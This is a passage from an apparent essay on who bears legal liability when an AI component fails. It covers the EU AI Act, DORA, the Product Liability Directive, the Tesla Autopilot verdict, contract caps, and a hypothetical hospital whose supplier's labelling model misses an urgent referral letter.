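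| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Compensation for people whom defective products injure | Covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms' use of technology suppliers | Applies since 17 January 2025 |

Amendments made in 2026 set the dates for Article 25. They postponed most rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for products.

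The AI Act places the main duties for a high-risk system on its "provider", normally the party that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. Article 25 also makes someone else the provider if they put their name on an existing high-risk system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that used a general office chatbot to sort emergency patients could become a provider.

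The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the draft Act because a customer could become responsible for how a model was trained and tested without being able to influence either. The duty to cooperate partly addresses that criticism, but the exception lets any supplier avoid the duty by putting a prohibition in its terms.

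Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

The referral service may well count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside body's approval, and the rule would then apply from August 2028. The service's provider would be whoever built it, which could be the hospital itself. Before that date, Article 25 gives the hospital no right to information from the supplier, so the hospital has to obtain that right by contract.

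Article 53, which already applies, covers general-purpose models. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

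The annex does not require an error rate, so a developer could supply every item on the list without giving its customers a figure for a failure mode table, though it would still have to explain the model's limitations in some form. The documents may also reach the labelling model's supplier but not the hospital. The supplier adapted a general-purpose model, so that model's developer must give it the documents. The labelling model does only one job and is probably not a general-purpose model itself, in which case Article 53 does not entitle the hospital to equivalent documents from the supplier.

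DORA holds a bank or insurer that uses outside technology services fully responsible at all times for meeting its obligations under the regulation and other financial services law. If a bank's fraud detection fails because a cloud provider has failed, the bank must still answer to its supervisor. The rule does not prevent the bank from suing the provider, and it does not decide who compensates a customer. DORA also requires certain contract terms. For important functions, for example, the contract must require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect its service, and the hospital would benefit from a similar clause.

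### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act regulates conduct and does not itself compensate injured patients. They can claim compensation under the national laws that implement the Product Liability Directive, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but does not have to show that anybody was careless.

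A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Only individuals can claim under it, so the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

Under the new directive, software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, left this open to dispute. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

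When a defective component makes a product defective, the product's maker is liable. The component's maker is also liable if the product's maker built the component in or agreed to its use. An organisation that develops a product for its own use can also count as a manufacturer, so a hospital that built its own referral service might count as one.

Suppose a court sets the patient's damages at €600,000 and finds both the supplier and the integrator liable. The patient can claim the whole sum from either, and the one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. The family doctor's poorly organised letter does not reduce what they owe the patient, even if it helped cause the harm, but the patient's own fault may.

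A component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's maker. The labelling model's supplier could use this defence if the hospital's software treated an unreadable reply as "routine".

For most products, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that is still under its control. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. These rules suit hosted models, which stay under their supplier's control.

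Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Where no more specific safety rule applies, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A manufacturer can also substantially modify its own product through an update. Under the directive's recitals, the product then counts as newly released, so a service that began in 2024 could come under the new rules after such an update.

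Proof is difficult when nobody can explain why a model chose a label, so a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or its causal role is likely. The company can then try to rebut this. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault-based claims easier in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025, so negligence remains a matter for national law.

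### A verdict that divided the fault

Courts have little experience of dividing responsibility between an AI system's maker and its user. The best-known example is a Florida case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

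In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette Law School, 2025). McGee had already settled with the claimants and was not a defendant at the trial.

| Award against Tesla | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, shared between them | $200 million |

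Tesla's 33 per cent share of responsibility reduced only the compensation it owed, not the punitive damages. In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) gives the jury's figure for Angulo's damages as $70 million, of which Tesla owes him 33 per cent, or $23.1 million. The two compensation awards imply total losses of about $129 million. Under a rule like the EU directive's, a maker whose defective product had contributed to the crash would have owed the claimants the full amount, and could then have pursued the driver for a share. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

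The claimants argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that automatic braking for objects beside the road might make a car brake for imaginary threats and be hit from behind. They also fear that manufacturers will leave out safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have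 added more.

McGee's admission establishes that his inattention was a cause, but not that it was the only one. By Porter and colleagues' test, a missing safeguard can also be a cause, provided that it would have worked. That is harder to establish, because a camera that noticed an inattentive driver might have achieved little while the driver kept pressing the accelerator. The point about other cars is also relevant, because under Florida law a design is judged by what was technically possible when the maker built it. But it is not conclusive, since a whole industry can neglect a feasible precaution.

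Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence at trial more than supported it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in the summer, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

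The punitive award looks more vulnerable than the division of fault. In 2025 a Florida state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical. The 33 per cent share of fault is one jury's judgement about one crash and can't be used as a formula for other cases, in which the user may have been attentive or the warning clearer.

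### What a contract can shift

Most disputes between a supplier and its business customers depend first on their contract. Cobbe and colleagues report that providers of AI services commonly disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when their services are used, and reserve the right to change or withdraw them at will. Software companies already disclaimed responsibility in the 1990s, when they sold programs on disks, but hosting gives them more control because they can alter the product after customers have started to rely on it.

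Such terms can leave the customer bearing most of the loss. Suppose the hospital pays the supplier €100,000 a year, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If the hospital has to pay the patient €600,000, it can recover at most €100,000, even if the supplier was entirely at fault. The contract may also require the customer to have a person review every output. The referral service would break that term whenever the two models agree on a letter, and the supplier could argue that the hospital had misused the model.

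The patient never signed the contract, so its terms do not limit the patient's claim. The Product Liability Directive also forbids companies to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract. If the patient sued the supplier under the directive, the supplier could have to pay the full €600,000. It might then try to recover the money from the hospital if the hospital had promised in the contract to cover such claims. Whether that promise is valid depends on national law. Some countries give injured people further protection, such as the United Kingdom, where a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

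A contract cannot change the facts that public duties depend on. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers often describe themselves as mere processors of personal data, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's highest court has consistently judged companies by what they do rather than by what their contracts call them. But this helps only once someone brings a case or opens an investigation.

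Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, but a hospital with some bargaining power should ask for notice of changes, records of the exact configuration used to label each letter, and continued access to old versions.

### One missed letter, two causes

Who is responsible depends on why the labelling model missed the letter. One possibility is that the model was working as the supplier had promised. The letter was typed, it concerned an adult, and the miss rate was still 2 per cent, so this was the one urgent letter a day that the hospital expected the model to miss. The other possibility is that the supplier had changed the software that runs the model without telling the hospital. The miss rate had risen from 2 to 3 per cent, but the version name had stayed the same, so the hospital's software accepted the label.

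| Kind of responsibility | Error within the stated limits | Unannounced change |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Both models and the hospital's design | The same, and perhaps the change |
| Task | The hospital had to limit the harm from expected misses | The supplier had to keep to its guarantee and, if the contract says so, announce the change |
| Blame | Perhaps nobody | Mainly the supplier, if it could have foreseen the effect |
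| Compensation | Uncertain | A stronger claim against the supplier |

If the error was within the limits, the hospital can point out that the service misdirects fewer urgent letters than its staff used to. That is a good reason to use the service, but it does not show that the hospital took every reasonable precaution. A court considering negligence might ask why the hospital did not also search the letters classed as routine for alarming phrases, which could have caught about half of the missed urgent letters.

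In a claim against the supplier for a defective product, the court would have to decide whether a product can be defective even though the supplier kept its promise to the hospital. No court has yet answered this question under the new directive. The legal test is the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a patient may expect more than the hospital agreed to buy. The supplier would answer that every sorting method misses some letters and that it had disclosed how many. Under the directive, courts must also consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so, and that description fits the checking model better than the labelling model.

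The unannounced change shifts most of the blame to the supplier. The hospital could defend itself by showing that it ran its nightly test. With a miss rate of 3 per cent, the model would miss about 12 of the 400 old letters. The hospital suspends its assurance case only when the model misses more than 12, so the test could easily have raised no alarm. The supplier could not avoid blame by showing that the original software was sound, because it made the change and still controlled the software.

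The patient would still have to connect the change to this particular letter. If the change only added misses, two out of every three letters that the model now misses would have gone wrong anyway. The probability that the change caused this miss is then one in three:

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33

On these figures alone, a court that asks whether the change more probably than not caused the harm would have to answer no for every patient, even though the change increased the misses by half. If the miss rate had risen from 2 to 5 per cent, the probability that the change caused a given patient's harm would be 60 per cent, and every patient would succeed on this point.

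If the supplier has kept the earlier configuration, somebody can run the letter through it to see whether it returns "urgent", which would be better evidence than the average. The result may be inconclusive if the fault is intermittent, like Anthropic's compiler bug, but repeated runs would at least give a probability for this letter. The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have made a difference, which is a medical question under either explanation.

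### The closest party or the one best able to prevent the harm

Holding the party closest to use liable has practical advantages. The patient knows the hospital but may never have heard of the supplier. The hospital chose to rely on the model, knows its own letters and can insure itself against claims. If it could avoid liability by buying a service instead of employing staff, it would have less reason to choose the service carefully. Similar reasoning supports DORA's rule that a bank remains answerable for work it has outsourced.

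The objection to holding the closest party responsible is that it may be unable to address the cause. A hospital that pays for the harm from every unannounced change still cannot prevent the next one. Porter and colleagues' warning about liability sinks applies to a small organisation as well as to a clerk, particularly when the supplier can limit its own liability by contract.

The alternative is to place liability on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, whom the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. That party differs between the two explanations. Suppose the supplier has 50 hospitals as customers and could announce every change for €10,000 a year in total. Without those announcements, each hospital might spend €20,000 a year on extra tests to detect changes, or €1 million in total, and still miss some. The supplier is therefore the better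 party to bear that risk. For errors within the stated limits, the hospital is often better placed, because it decides how many letters people read and knows how many early appointments it can offer.

However, applying this principle directly to patients could leave them waiting for years while the companies argued about who should have prevented what. The companies would hold the evidence, and the cheapest precaution might become obvious only after the accident.

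The better arrangement lets the patient claim the full sum from any liable party that is easy to pursue, then divides the cost according to who could have prevented the failure. The Product Liability Directive comes close to this for manufacturers, but it is weak on the second step because a contractual cap on the supplier's liability can leave the hospital with the cost. The hospital could reasonably accept a cap for errors within the supplier's stated limits, because it can plan for them, but it should refuse one for changes that the supplier does not announce.
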